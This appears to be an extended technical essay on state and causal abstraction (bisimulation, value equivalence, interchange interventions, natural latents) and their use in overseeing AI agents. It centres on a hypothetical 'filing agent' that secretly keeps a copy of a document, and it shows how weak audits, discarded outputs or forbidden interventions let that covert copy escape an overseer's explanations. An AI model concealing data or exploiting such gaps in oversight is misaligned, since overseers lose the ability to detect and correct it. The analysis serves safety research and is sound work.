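| Each action's share of the total of e^Q* | 2ε[\|A\| / (1 − γ) + εk + k] / (1 − γ)² |

In the last two rows, the totals for two merged states may differ by at most k times ε.

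The first bound comes from adding up small mistakes. Q-values in the merged model are within ε / (1 − γ) of the true ones, so the action that looks best can be worse than the true best action by at most twice that. The agent may make such a mistake at every step, which contributes another factor of 1 / (1 − γ).

These bounds grow quickly. When γ is 0.9, the first is 200ε and, for an environment with five states, the second is 9,200ε. No policy can earn more than 10 in total, so the first bound is meaningless once ε reaches 0.05, and the second from about 0.0011. The bounds can also be far too pessimistic. F0 and F1 differ by 4.263 in the value of "audit", so if they share a class, the first bound permits a loss of about 853. The actual loss is zero because the agent never audits.

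As with the bisimulation metric, a weak enough audit brings F0 and F1 within the tolerance. The theorem then bounds the reward the agent loses by merging them, but not the undetected harm, which is what worries an overseer.

A tolerance also brings back the problem Li described, that closeness alone does not sort states into classes. Abel avoids this by rounding every Q* value up to a multiple of a step d and merging states whose rounded values all match. For rewards between 0 and 1, the loss is then at most 2d / (1 − γ)².

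### Models that are right for some policies

An agent can also plan with a model that is wrong about the world, as long as the errors don't affect its calculations. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, make this precise with the Bellman update, the basic step of planning. Given a guess v for the value of every state, the update for a policy π is

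T_π v(s) = expected value of [ r + γ · v(s′) ]

where r is the immediate reward and s′ is the next state when π chooses the action. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and a given set of functions v, if all these updates agree.

Suppose V* is the only function, and a false model of the filing agent says that filing the document destroys the copy, so that "next" leads from W1 to F0. Since F0 and F1 have the same V*, every update is the same in both models, whatever the policy. The false model is therefore value equivalent to the true one, even though it is wrong about the one fact the overseer cares about.

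Adding policies or functions rules out more models. Grimm and colleagues prove that if the rewards are known, and the m policies and k functions are suitably independent, the set of value-equivalent transition models has dimension at most |S|(|S||A| − mk). For the filing agent this bound is 5(10 − mk), which falls to zero with two policies and five functions, leaving only the true model. With fewer policies or functions, the designer has some freedom to choose a simpler model. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) describes the benefit as being able to disregard aspects of the environment unrelated to the task.

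MuZero, a DeepMind algorithm from the late 2010s, put this idea into practice. It reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model that predicts rewards, values and its own choice of moves, without having to predict the next image or board position. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) examined how accurate such models were. They trained 30 agents each on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart) and Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They then used each agent's model to predict the reward that various policies would collect over a limited number of steps, and compared the predictions with the rewards collected in the real environment.

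The models were generally too inaccurate to evaluate policies reliably, and their predictions became worse the further a policy was from the one that had collected the training data. This limited how much an agent could improve by planning. The limit was less severe in MuZero because its search favours moves to which its policy network already assigns high probability, and the model is more accurate for those moves.

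This failure is a problem for an overseer, because asking what would happen if somebody audited the agent means asking about a policy the agent doesn't follow. He et al. tested an old algorithm on three small, fully visible environments, so their error rates are weak evidence about current systems. But the cause they identify, training on data from a narrow set of policies, could affect any model learned that way.

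### Learning the classes from reward

When the input is camera images, nobody can list the states and compare them in pairs. Two methods, DeepMDP (2019) and deep bisimulation for control (2021), instead train a neural network, called an encoder, to turn each image into a short list of numbers. In *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Allen, Parikh and colleagues explain that both methods train the encoder together with a model that predicts the reward and the next encoded state. These two predictions correspond to the two conditions of bisimulation, so an encoder that supports both has learned an approximate bisimulation.

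When rewards are rare, an encoder can collapse by mapping every image to zero, which makes the next encoded state perfectly predictable because it is always zero. Only the reward prediction prevents this, and it has little effect if the training data contain hardly any reward. This is a case of Jenner's observation that merging all states is trivially exact. If the reward is zero everywhere, a single class containing every state satisfies both conditions of bisimulation, so the collapsed encoder is correct by that standard.

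One remedy is to make the model predict the next image itself. This prevents the collapse, but Allen and colleagues object that the encoder must keep everything in the image, including the wallpaper. Their own method needs no reward. They train one network to work out which action led from one encoded state to the next, and another to tell real pairs of consecutive states from false ones. On a 6 × 6 grid world shown as images, an agent using the resulting encoder learned as well as one given its exact position.

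If the copy is visible somewhere in the input, this method favours keeping it. A real step never takes the agent from W0 to F1, so a network that can detect the copy will be better at spotting false pairs. For the same reason, the method would favour keeping any other feature that persists from one step to the next, however harmless.

Allen and colleagues also point out that merging states can make the past relevant to prediction. Suppose half of the agents in the class "filed" have a copy. The merged model predicts an alarm half of the time after an audit. But an agent that has already passed a perfect audit has no copy and will pass every later one. The merged model cannot account for this because its predictions depend only on the current class.

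### Tuning the detail to the task

Exact bisimulation gave no compression at all on three standard problems that Rosas tried: Four Rooms (navigation), Taxi (collecting and delivering passengers) and DoorKey (finding a key to open a door). Rosas's alternative uses rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that studies how much a message can shrink for a given amount of error. It assigns states and actions to classes, possibly at random, and minimises

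(information kept about states) + λ · (information kept about actions) + β · (average distortion)

The distortion measures how different two state-action pairs are for planning. Increasing β makes the abstraction finer, and λ sets the penalty on detail about actions relative to detail about states.

The first abstractions to reach optimal performance kept an effective 32 per cent of the state-action pairs in Four Rooms, 16 per cent in Taxi and 13 per cent in DoorKey. In Taxi most of the reduction came from the actions, because picking up and dropping off passengers matter only in a few places. Rosas attributes the advantage over bisimulation to the method's tolerance of errors that may be irrelevant to the best policy. The distortion is also an average over a distribution of states that the designer chooses. If F1 is rare in that distribution, merging it with F0 adds little distortion even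 when the reward depends on the copy.

Time can be coarse-grained as well. Huang, Freed and Choset (2026), in *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models*, study agents that plan with skills, short programs of behaviour such as "drive to the next junction". A driver who plans turn by turn has to know which lane the car is in, but one who can choose "drive to the shop" needs only a rough position, because lane choice is part of the skill. Huang and colleagues define bisimulation over skills instead of single actions, and prove that if an agent replaces its skills with sequences of those skills, the coarsest bisimulation stays the same or becomes coarser.

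They tested this on AntMaze, in which a simulated four-legged robot finds its way through a maze. As the skills became longer, the learned states kept the robot's position and lost the details of its body. With 20-step skills, a state carried about 56 bits, and a separate network could recover the position from it with an R² of 0.98, where 1 is perfect. With 5-step skills and a looser limit on information, a state carried 121 bits, but the network recovered the position less accurately, with an R² of 0.90. Planning with long skills also kept working under tighter limits on information than planning with short ones.

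Forgetting the joints of a robot's legs is sensible, but the filing agent shows a less welcome case. Suppose a planner can choose only "audit" or the skill "next, next", which files the document and takes it out again. If the agent starts in a working state, it is working again whenever the planner gets to choose, and auditing a working agent reveals nothing, so W0 and W1 now share a class even under bisimulation. The filed states still differ, but the agent passes through them only in the middle of a skill, when the planner cannot audit it.

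### When the reward leaves out the harm

Some Victorian wallpapers contained arsenic. An abstraction built for washing dishes would ignore that too, and the dishes would be just as clean.

In the filing agent, the first two abstractions kept the copy only because an alarm stops the agent from earning reward. Suppose instead that an alarm has no consequences, so "next" takes the agent from L back to W1. The reward then never depends on the copy. Even model-irrelevance, the finest of the five abstractions, now has just two classes, {W0, W1} and {F0, F1, L}. The quotient is exact and supports optimal planning, but it hides both the copy and the alarm.

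Defenders of the approach can reply that the fault lies with the reward, and that anyone who cares about the copy should add it as a further signal. This works well in the original example. If the agent loses 0.1 for each step on which it holds a copy, W1 is worth 4.263 while W0 is still worth 5.263, and the first four abstractions all separate them. π*-irrelevance doesn't, because "next" is still the best action everywhere. The overseer can also leave the agent's training reward unchanged and compute the classes from a separate signal. With the copy as the only signal, model-irrelevance gives {W0, F0} and {W1, F1, L}, the two-class quotient that tracks only the harm. The overseer can also use the extra signal to detect the false model in which filing destroys the copy, since the updates would disagree for a function that equals 1 when there is a copy and 0 otherwise.

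But somebody must first think of the harm and be able to measure it. If the signal comes from a person who sees only the labels, it is the same for W0 and W1, so it cannot distinguish them. This causes further trouble when that person's feedback is used for training.

A designer can try to cover unforeseen harms by using many signals at once. Huang and colleagues train a single encoder for many goals, and in theory the best such encoder is a bisimulation for all of them. Walsh and colleagues keep any feature that is relevant in at least one sample task. Their guarantee requires many samples, and they warn that the chosen features may not be enough if there are few samples or a new task is unusual. However many tasks are used, a harm that matters in none of them remains invisible.

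Grimm and colleagues show that if a model is value equivalent for a set of functions, it is also value equivalent for every weighted sum of them, so the set may cover a harm the designer never thought of. But if every function in the set has the same value in W0 and W1, so does every weighted sum, and none of them can express the copy. To be sure of covering every possible harm, the designer would need enough functions for their weighted sums to include every function of the state. If there are also enough policies, only the true model is value equivalent, so the designer can't simplify it at all.

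## Preserving the effects of interventions on chosen variables

An overseer may want a short, true answer to a specific question, such as why the filing agent sent a particular message, rather than an explanation that covers every possible harm. Causal abstraction lets them choose which variables the answer mentions without having to express their interest as a reward. The explanation must get the causal relations among those variables right, so changing one of them in the real system should have the effects that the explanation predicts.

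### The priest and the bank robber

In a well-known story, a priest asks the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robs banks, and Sutton answers, "Because that's where the money is." Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Doing Things for Reasons* suggests this is funny either because the answer explains almost nothing or because it is so obviously right that the question looks stupid.

The philosopher Alan Garfinkel used a story about a priest and the bank robber Sutton, which *50 words for snow 6 explanations and phenomena* describes as apocryphal, to show that a why-question contains a hidden contrast. The priest asks Sutton why he robs banks, meaning why he does so rather than earning an honest living. Sutton explains why he robs banks rather than grocery shops, which answers that question well but doesn't help the priest.

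In *Pragmatics of Explanation*, van Fraassen (1980) defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question. On this view, what counts as an explanation depends on which alternatives the questioner has in mind and what kind of answer they would accept as relevant. "Why did the agent send that message?" might mean "rather than no message", "rather than a different message" or "rather than asking for permission first", and the answers may involve quite different variables.

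Even a simple claim about what would have happened can depend on the speaker. In an example from van Fraassen, a fuse leads to a barrel of gunpowder. One person says that if Tom lit the fuse, there would be an explosion. Another, who knows that Tom is cautious and would disconnect the fuse first, says there would be no explosion. Van Fraassen suggests that they don't contradict each other, because they hold different facts fixed. He concludes that science alone does not imply such claims.

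In a causal model, the two speakers must specify which variable they are changing, and each claim is then either true or false. One speaker intervenes on the fuse, setting it alight and leaving everything else as it is. The other intervenes on Tom's decision, and Tom then disconnects the fuse.

The questioner also has to choose how finely to describe the cause. *Causal Abstraction* repeats an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a trainer has taught a bird to peck at anything red. If the bird pecks at a crimson target, saying that it pecked because the target was crimson would be misleading, since it would have pecked at scarlet too. Yablo and James Woodward hold that a cause should be proportional to its effect, which here means that crimson and scarlet belong in one class, "red". But the right class depends on the effect. If the bird pecks harder at crimson than at scarlet,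 "red" explains whether it pecks but not how hard.

### Grouping images by what they cause

Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, show how to find such classes when the cause is an image and nobody knows in advance which features matter. They sort images in two ways, both relative to some behaviour, such as a person pressing a button. Two images share an observational class if the behaviour is equally likely whichever one appears. They share a causal class if the behaviour is equally likely whichever one somebody puts in place while changing nothing else.

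In their main example, an image may contain a horizontal bar, a vertical bar, both or neither. A horizontal bar makes the behaviour more likely. A hidden factor produces vertical bars and also makes the behaviour more likely, so a vertical bar predicts the behaviour without affecting it, as a barometer's needle predicts the weather.

A made-up example shows how the classes differ. Suppose the behaviour has a baseline chance of 10 per cent, the hidden factor adds 40 percentage points, and a horizontal bar adds 30. The hidden factor is present half the time.

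| Image contains | Chance of the behaviour when the image appears naturally | Chance when somebody puts the image there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither bar | 10% | 30% |
| Vertical bar only | 50% | 30% |
| Horizontal bar only | 40% | 60% |
| Both bars | 80% | 60% |

The four observational classes combine in pairs to form two causal classes. According to the causal coarsening theorem, almost all the probability distributions that produce a given observational partition have a causal partition that is the same or coarser. Researchers can therefore sort the images by observation first, which takes little effort, and then experiment on one image from each class. Here four experiments would be enough, however many images there are.

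"Almost all" means that the exceptions have measure zero, so a distribution picked at random has probability zero of being one. An exception arises if the hidden factor and the horizontal bar both add 30 points. Images with only a vertical bar and images with only a horizontal bar are then both associated with a 40 per cent chance of the behaviour, so they share an observational class. But putting them in place gives chances of 25 and 55 per cent respectively. This requires two numbers to match exactly, which is unlikely in a natural scene, but less so if somebody has a reason to make harmful and harmless inputs look alike.

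Each partition is also specific to one behaviour, since an image that doesn't affect the button may strongly affect something else. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015) extends the theorem to effects that also have many detailed states to sort, but somebody still has to choose the effect.

### When a simple causal model agrees with a detailed one

Most systems have multiple causes and effects. A structural causal model represents such a system by giving each variable an equation that determines its value from other variables and outside factors. Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a fixed value and leaving the other equations unchanged.

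In *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) ask when two structural equation models can describe the same system at different levels of detail. They use total cholesterol as an example of a variable that leaves out too much detail. Researchers once treated it as a cause of heart disease, but some experiments found that raising it increased the disease and others that it reduced it. According to the medical consensus cited in the paper, LDL cholesterol is harmful and HDL cholesterol is protective, so two diets can raise the total by the same amount and have opposite effects on the heart. Raising total cholesterol is not a well-defined intervention, because its effect depends on how someone does it.

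To exclude such cases, they define an exact transformation. It needs a map τ from the states of the detailed model to the states of the simple one, and a map ω from the allowed interventions on the detailed model to interventions on the simple one. For every allowed intervention i,

P_simple(after ω(i)) = τ(P_detailed(after i))

where P is the probability distribution over states. We can intervene on the detailed system and then simplify the result, or simplify the intervention and carry it out on the simple model, and must get the same answer either way. This is the causal counterpart of the condition for an exact quotient, with interventions in place of steps in time.

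The map ω must also send at least one detailed intervention to each intervention on the simple model. It must preserve order too, so that if one detailed intervention adds to another, its counterpart in the simple model adds to the other's counterpart. If ω did not preserve order, leaving the detailed system alone could correspond to intervening on the simple one.

Rubenstein and colleagues prove that several familiar simplifications are exact. We can drop variables that affect nothing else, and in a model without causal loops we can drop variables that no allowed intervention touches. In a linear model, we can replace a group of causes and a group of effects with their averages, provided that every cause has the same total influence on the effects, which is not true of LDL and HDL. But these results hold only for particular sets of interventions. In the averaging example, an experimenter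 may set all the causes at once but not one of them alone. Rubenstein and colleagues warn that allowing more interventions would make their transformations inexact.

### The kettle and the election

A simplification should drop only inessential differences. Beckers and Halpern (2019), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, accept that what counts as inessential is "to some extent in the eye of the beholder". But they think the definition of an exact transformation is far too permissive, and show this with two unrelated models that are exact transformations of each other.

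One model could describe a kettle and the other an election. In the only circumstances with nonzero probability, the kettle boils and the Greens win. The only allowed intervention is to do nothing, and τ maps every state of the kettle to "the Greens win". Leaving the kettle alone and applying τ then gives the same result as leaving the election alone, a Green victory. The definition requires nothing more, so the election model is an exact simplification of the kettle model. A similar map makes the kettle model an exact simplification of the election model.

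Beckers and Halpern respond with a series of stricter definitions:

| Definition | What it requires | What it excludes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact transformation | Both routes agree, for one distribution of outside factors | Total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease |
| Uniform transformation | They agree for every distribution of outside factors | Matches that depend on a special choice of probabilities |
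| τ-abstraction | The map between states also determines which interventions correspond, and reaches every simple state | Arbitrary pairings of interventions, and simple models with invented extra variables |
| Strong τ-abstraction | We may make every intervention on the simple model, and every detailed intervention that has a counterpart | Simple variables that nobody can set separately |
| Constructive abstraction | Each simple variable summarises its own cluster of detailed variables | Possibly nothing more |

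The last entry reflects a conjecture by Beckers and Halpern that, apart from some technical conditions, every strong abstraction is already constructive.

They say that uniform transformations exclude their two unrelated models, but this seems to be a slip. Whatever happens to the kettle, τ gives "the Greens win", and we can always choose a distribution for the election that makes the Greens win. The next definition does exclude the pair, because τ never maps to a state in which the Greens lose.

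The definition of τ-abstraction also prevents a subtler trick. Suppose one model has a switch that controls a lamp, and the experimenter may set only the switch. A second model has a switch and a lamp with no connection between them, and the experimenter may only set both to the same value. If we pair "turn on the switch" in the first model with "turn on both" in the second, every permitted experiment gives matching results, and the models are uniform transformations of each other even though only one has a wire. τ-abstraction rules out this pairing. Because the states of the two models correspond one to one, "turn on the switch" has to correspond to "turn on the switch", and then the lamps behave differently.

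*Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) describes a similar oddity, an exact transformation in which a real causal link disappears from the simple model, and says that Beckers and Halpern's definitions resolve the problem. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) avoids the trick with probabilities differently, by requiring interventions to match regardless of the probabilities.

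### Ninety-nine voters

Beckers and Halpern's main illustration is a vote by 99 people on a proposition. The campaign can run either, both or neither of two advertisements. The voters fall into three groups of 33, and members of a group respond to the advertisements in the same way. The detailed model has a variable for each advertisement, each vote and the overall total. The simple model keeps the advertisements but replaces the 99 votes with three group totals, and replaces the overall total with a variable for who won.

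If the only interventions are to run or withdraw advertisements, the simple model is an exact transformation of the detailed one. It remains accurate if we also allow setting all 33 votes in a group, since this fixes the group's total. With interventions like these added, it becomes a constructive abstraction whose clusters are the three groups of votes, the two advertisements and the overall total.

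But if somebody makes voter 3 vote in favour, the group's total could be anything from 1 to 33. This neither fixes the total nor leaves it free, so no intervention on the simple model corresponds to it. Beckers and Halpern stress that the example works only because nobody may intervene on a single voter.

The simple model is enough for a campaign manager who is deciding which advertisements to buy. An investigator who suspects that somebody bribed voter 3 needs a more detailed model, because the simple one cannot represent what would have happened if voter 3 had not taken the money. Both want a causal model of the same election, but they disagree about which interventions it should cover. Beckers and Halpern leave that choice to the modeller, who might include only interventions on variables under our control.

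In another of their examples, the modeller uses this freedom to make a simple model qualify as an abstraction. The detailed variables are an object's speed, height and mass, and the simple ones are its kinetic and potential energy. If we fix the mass, every combination of energies is still possible, so by the rule for matching interventions, changing the mass counts as doing nothing in the simple model. But it changes both energies, so the simple model is not a strong abstraction. Beckers and Halpern point out that it becomes a τ-abstraction if we rule out interventions that change the mass alone.

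Forbidding some interventions is reasonable for a physicist who studies objects of constant mass. An overseer should be more cautious, because forbidding an intervention can make a wrong model count as exact.

Researchers still don't agree on which definition to use. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) shows that many existing definitions are special cases of a single mathematical scheme, and proposes a stricter definition. It requires each equation in the simple model to match a specific arrangement of parts in the detailed model, so that the two models agree mechanism by mechanism as well as in the effects of interventions.

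### From voters to neurons

A neural network is already a causal model. Its variables are the activations (the numbers that its artificial neurons compute), and its equations are the network's calculations. It is far easier to experiment on than an electorate, because researchers know every equation and can set any activation to any value as often as they like.

*Causal Abstraction* applies the theory to networks. The detailed model L is the network and the simple model H is an algorithm that a person can read. An alignment map assigns a cluster of neurons to each variable of the algorithm, and says which patterns of activity in the cluster stand for which values. Any neurons left over are "forgotten". The algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that the alignment covers,

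τ(result of L after i) = result of H after ω(i)

Every alignment consists of three operations: ignoring some variables, merging groups of variables into one, and merging the values of a variable. In the example of the 99 voters, merging the 33 votes in a group gives one variable with 2³³ possible values, and merging the values with equal totals reduces these to 34.

The main worked example is hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of shapes, such as (pentagon, pentagon) and (triangle, square). The correct output is "true" if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither, and "false" otherwise. An obvious algorithm checks whether the left pair matches, then whether the right pair matches, then whether the two answers are the same. Correct outputs alone would not show that a network uses this algorithm, so we have to look inside the network.

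The tool for this is the interchange intervention. We run the network on a base input and replace the activity of one cluster of neurons with the activity it had on another input, the source. We then do the same to the corresponding variable in the algorithm. Let the base be the input above, which has a matching left pair and an unmatched right pair, so the output is "false". Let the source be (square, pentagon) and (triangle, triangle). If we copy the answer for the right pair from the source, the algorithm has two matching pairs and changes its output to "true". A network that uses the algorithm should also change its output to "true" when we copy the activity of the corresponding neurons.

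For this example, the researchers set the weights of a small network by hand to implement the algorithm. With three shapes, there are 81 possible inputs, 6,561 combinations of a base and one source, and 531,441 combinations of a base and two sources. The network matched the algorithm on all of them.

Jenner and colleagues (2023), in a comparison of several ways to test explanations of networks, point out that interchange interventions save researchers the work of writing out what every pattern of activity means. Each pattern stands for whatever value the algorithm computes on the same input. The drawback is that the test covers only patterns that some available input produces.

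Few trained networks match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. If a network agreed with the algorithm on 6,000 of the 6,561 tests with one source, its IIA on those tests would be about 91 per cent. IIA measures only agreement between outputs, so even a score of 100 per cent does not show that the network's intermediate steps all match the algorithm's.

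### When a variable is spread over several neurons

In a trained network, a single neuron often helps to represent several things at once. *Causal Abstraction* gives a small example. Two variables, x₁ and x₂, are each 0 or 1, and the network has to output whether both are 1. It stores them in two neurons, but rotated by 20 degrees:

y₁ = 0.94x₁ + 0.34x₂

y₂ = −0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

Neither neuron stands for x₁ or x₂. Suppose the base input has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the source has x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, and we copy y₁ from the source. If we undo the rotation to see what the network now represents, we get x₁ ≈ 0.44 and x₂ ≈ −0.20, values that appear in neither input. If we instead rotate the activity back by 20 degrees, copy the first coordinate and rotate forward again, we change x₁ to 0 and leave x₂ unchanged.

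Nobody knows the right rotation for a real network in advance. Distributed alignment search keeps the network's weights fixed and trains a rotation until interchange interventions in the rotated coordinates have the effects that the algorithm predicts. When researchers trained a network on hierarchical equality instead of setting its weights by hand, they could not tell from the weights whether it used the algorithm, but distributed alignment search found a rotation under which the algorithm was an abstraction of the network.

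*Causal Abstraction* also allows maps more complicated than rotations, since some networks may not store their variables along straight lines. That raises the question of how much freedom the map can have before the match stops being informative.

Somebody also has to supply the algorithm before the search begins, and the training searches only for the variables in that algorithm. In the example, an explainer interested only in x₁ could find the direction for x₁ and never learn that x₂ exists.

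### The message and the traffic

Something similar can happen with the filing agent. Suppose that it sends its owner a message whenever it stores the document, and that a secret copy causes extra outgoing traffic. Leaving out the alarm, we can describe the agent with four variables:

| State | D: document stored | C: copy kept | M: message sent | T: extra traffic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
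| W0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| W1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| F0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| F1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Outside factors determine D and C. The other two equations are M = D and T = C.

The overseer asks why the agent sent the message and receives the explanation "D causes M". The agent also produces traffic, which the explainer has to set aside. Jenner and colleagues describe the standard way to do this, which is to add a final step to the network that discards every part of the output nobody wants to explain. Here that step keeps the message, M, and discards the traffic, T. Similarly, researchers often explain only a network's loss, a single number that measures how wrong its output is, rather than the output itself.

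The explanation now passes every test. If we set D to 1, the agent sends the message, and if we set M directly, D does not change, both as predicted. If we set C to 0 or 1, every combination of D and M remains possible, so this counts as doing nothing in the simple model, and neither D nor M changes. "D causes M" is therefore a constructive abstraction, the strictest kind in Beckers and Halpern's series, with no intervention forbidden. Its clusters are {D} and {M}, with {C, T} left over. Like the overseer's labels, this abstraction does not reveal the copy.

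If the overseer removes the forgetting step, the explanation also has to cover T, which "D causes M" does not explain. The explainer might add T as a third variable that depends only on unknown outside factors. Setting C still counts as doing nothing in the simple model, but it changes T, so the explanation fails for the same reason the energy model failed when somebody changed the mass.

The explainer can fix this honestly by adding C to the explanation, or they can declare that nobody may intervene on C. In the second case, they can drop C under Rubenstein and colleagues' theorem, which allows dropping any variable that no allowed intervention acts on. The three-variable model becomes exact again, and the traffic looks like background noise.

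The choice of definition matters here too, because Beckers and Halpern's strong abstraction includes a test that sets C, even though C does not appear in the explanation, while the definition in *Causal Abstraction* leaves out interventions on forgotten neurons. Suppose an explanation predicts no extra traffic, and the agent keeps a copy only when something prompts it to. The explanation passes every test on D, M and T unless one of the test inputs happens to make the agent keep a copy. An overseer who uses the definition in *Causal Abstraction* should therefore also intervene on the neurons that the explanation ignores and check whether anything changes.

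A defender of causal abstraction can fairly reply that the explainer has hidden nothing, because the explanation includes the forgetting step and the list of allowed interventions, and anyone who reads them can see that it does not cover the traffic. The overseer can then ask about T and get an equally exact answer, "C causes T". But this works only because the copy has a visible effect to ask about. If the agent kept the copy and sent no traffic, "D causes M" would account for its entire output without a forgetting step. Somebody would have to think of the copy before asking about it, just as somebody has to think of a harm before including it in a reward.

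## Letting the system fix its own classes

If the important distinctions were already there in the agent or the world, an overseer could find them without knowing what to look for. Temperature seems to be like this. Nobody had to decide that it should matter, and people who study gases for very different reasons all end up using it.

Any method for finding such classes has to exclude two abstractions that are exact for every system, one that merges nothing and one that merges everything. In *Research agenda*, Jenner proposes to exclude the one that merges nothing by asking for the smallest possible abstraction, and the one that merges everything by asking for an abstraction that predicts the parts of the output we care about. The second requirement reintroduces the observer's purpose, and Jenner admits that much of the difficulty is that both requirements are vague. Two lines of research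 try to find the classes without relying on a purpose.

### Natural latents

*Abstractions are not Natural* summarises the natural abstraction hypothesis as the claim that the world has fairly short summaries, useful for prediction, which a wide variety of minds will come to share. The hypothesis comes from John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher. In the 2022 AXRP interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he treats abstraction as mostly a fact about the structure of the world. A further claim is that evolution or training will organise a system internally to reflect that structure. If both claims are true, an overseer can expect to find familiar concepts inside an unfamiliar AI.

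Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one observer's concepts are sure to translate into another's. Their observers make the same predictions but may explain them with different latent variables, which are model quantities that nobody observes directly.

Suppose a friend sends two postcards from one holiday. Each names the city and describes a lunch picked at random from the local dishes. The city is a natural latent over the two cards because it meets two conditions, mediation and redundancy. Mediation means that once we know the city, we learn nothing more about one card by reading the other. Redundancy means that we can identify the city from either card alone.

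Together, these conditions rule out both useless abstractions. An empty latent is redundant, but it doesn't mediate because it leaves the agreement between the cards unexplained. If the latent instead contains every word on both cards, it mediates, but you can't work out the other lunch from one card, so it isn't redundant.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that any latent that mediates determines the natural latent. Another observer might also keep track of the friend's hotel and budget, but if their latent explains everything the cards have in common, we can work out the city from it. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that only natural latents have this guarantee. The other observer could use the full text of either card as a latent, since each trivially mediates, so a latent that we can recover in both cases must be redundant.

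The theorem tolerates small errors. In the worked example, somebody tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and does the same with another 1,000 tosses. The two answers nearly always match, so knowing the first leaves an average uncertainty of only 0.058 bits about the second, compared with 1 bit for a fair toss. The theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias determines the first answer to within about 0.12 bits.

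Many systems have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if we can learn some fact with certainty from each observation alone, and the observations are independent given that fact. Two coins that land the same way nine times in ten have no exact natural latent, because seeing one coin doesn't let us know anything about the other with certainty.

For the filing agent, suppose the two observations are Monday's log and Tuesday's log. If the logs contain only labels and nobody audits, the natural latent is the agent's position in its cycle of working and filing, and doesn't include the copy. If the copy causes extra traffic every day and the logs include traffic, the copy is part of the natural latent. But if the agent sends the copy out once, on Tuesday, the copy fails the redundancy condition because Monday's log has no trace of it. The same is true of any harm that leaves a trace in only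 one of the logs, however serious it is.

### Disagreement over how to divide the world

One objection in Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner's 2023 critique of Wentworth's work is that natural abstractions depend on how the observer divides the world into variables. Suppose two particles are either both near position +10 or both near −10, each with a small random error. Either position reveals which side the particles are on, so the side is redundant. Physicists also describe pairs of particles by their midpoint and the gap between them, which gives the same information as the two positions. The midpoint reveals the side but the gap does not, so the side is not redundant in this description.

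Wentworth replied that the universe strongly favours some divisions over others. Physical influence is local, so sensible variables describe local patches of the world and do not mix distant ones. Jenner was not convinced, because it seems reasonable to describe many particles by their centre of mass and their distances from it. Wentworth and Lorell leave the question open by assuming that both observers can agree on some way to divide the observations.

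The reply is weaker for a neural network than for a gas. The neurons in a layer often have no meaningful positions, and a network may store its variables in rotated directions instead of single neurons. Dividing the layer by neurons can then give different natural latents from dividing it by those directions, and we can't use physical distance to decide which division is right.

Chan, Lang and Jenner also objected that Wentworth's results concern information and do not address how a system encodes it. Some functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The output of such a function may contain all the information in the input and still be useless to anyone trying to recover the input. Wentworth agreed that this was a gap. The 2025 theorem has the same gap, because it guarantees that one observer's latent is a function of the other's without limiting how hard that function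 is to compute. An AI's concepts could determine ours, and we might still have no practical way to read the AI's concepts.

A third objection was that the theorems dealt with infinite limits, while real abstractions are finite. Wentworth accepted this as well, and the error bounds in the 2025 paper partly answer it. The critics also wanted experiments. The 2025 paper contains worked examples but no tests on neural networks.

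### Merging histories that have the same future

Computational mechanics, a field that grew out of physics in the 1980s, starts from what an observer can do and see. It puts two histories in the same class, called a causal state, if they give the same probabilities of future outcomes for every possible sequence of future actions. The causal states and the probabilities of moving between them make up a model called the ε-transducer. Nixon's quotient forms its classes similarly but limits the observer's memory and time.

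Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, use this theory to design simulated worlds for testing AI agents before release. The title refers to a thought experiment in which a computer feeds a disembodied brain signals so convincing that the brain cannot tell it is in a vat. A simulation for testing a robot only has to reproduce the interface, which gives the probability of every sequence of outcomes for every sequence of actions. It does not have to include the quantum physics of the whole planet. No agent, however intelligent, can distinguish two worlds with the same interface.

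They prove that merging states of a simulated world is a valid reduction if and only if the merger is a bisimulation. A valid reduction preserves the interface and leaves a model whose next step depends only on its current state and the latest action and outcome. They then consider predictive models, whose states contain no information about future outcomes beyond what the history provides. Every predictive model of an interface reduces by bisimulation to the same smallest one, the ε-transducer. Two people who separately build predictive models of the same interface and simplify them as far as possible will therefore end up with the same classes, apart from their names, without having to decide which differences are important.

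The mathematics also works with the roles reversed, when an overseer acts on an AI agent and records the outcomes. Suppose the overseer receives a filing agent that is working and is equally likely to have a copy or not. The causal states then depend on the interface:

| Actions available | What the overseer records | Causal states |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Next" | Labels | Working; filed |
| "Next" and a perfect audit | Labels | Working, untested; filed, untested; working, cleared; filed, cleared; alarm |
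| "Next" and an audit that detects a copy half the time | Labels | Infinitely many |
| "Next" | Labels and traffic caused by the copy | The starting state, then W0, W1, F0 and F1 |

All four rows describe the same kind of agent. The ε-transducer is unique in each row, but the theorem does not determine which row to use. If nothing the overseer recorded ever varied, the correct answer would be a single class containing every history, which is again one of the two useless abstractions.

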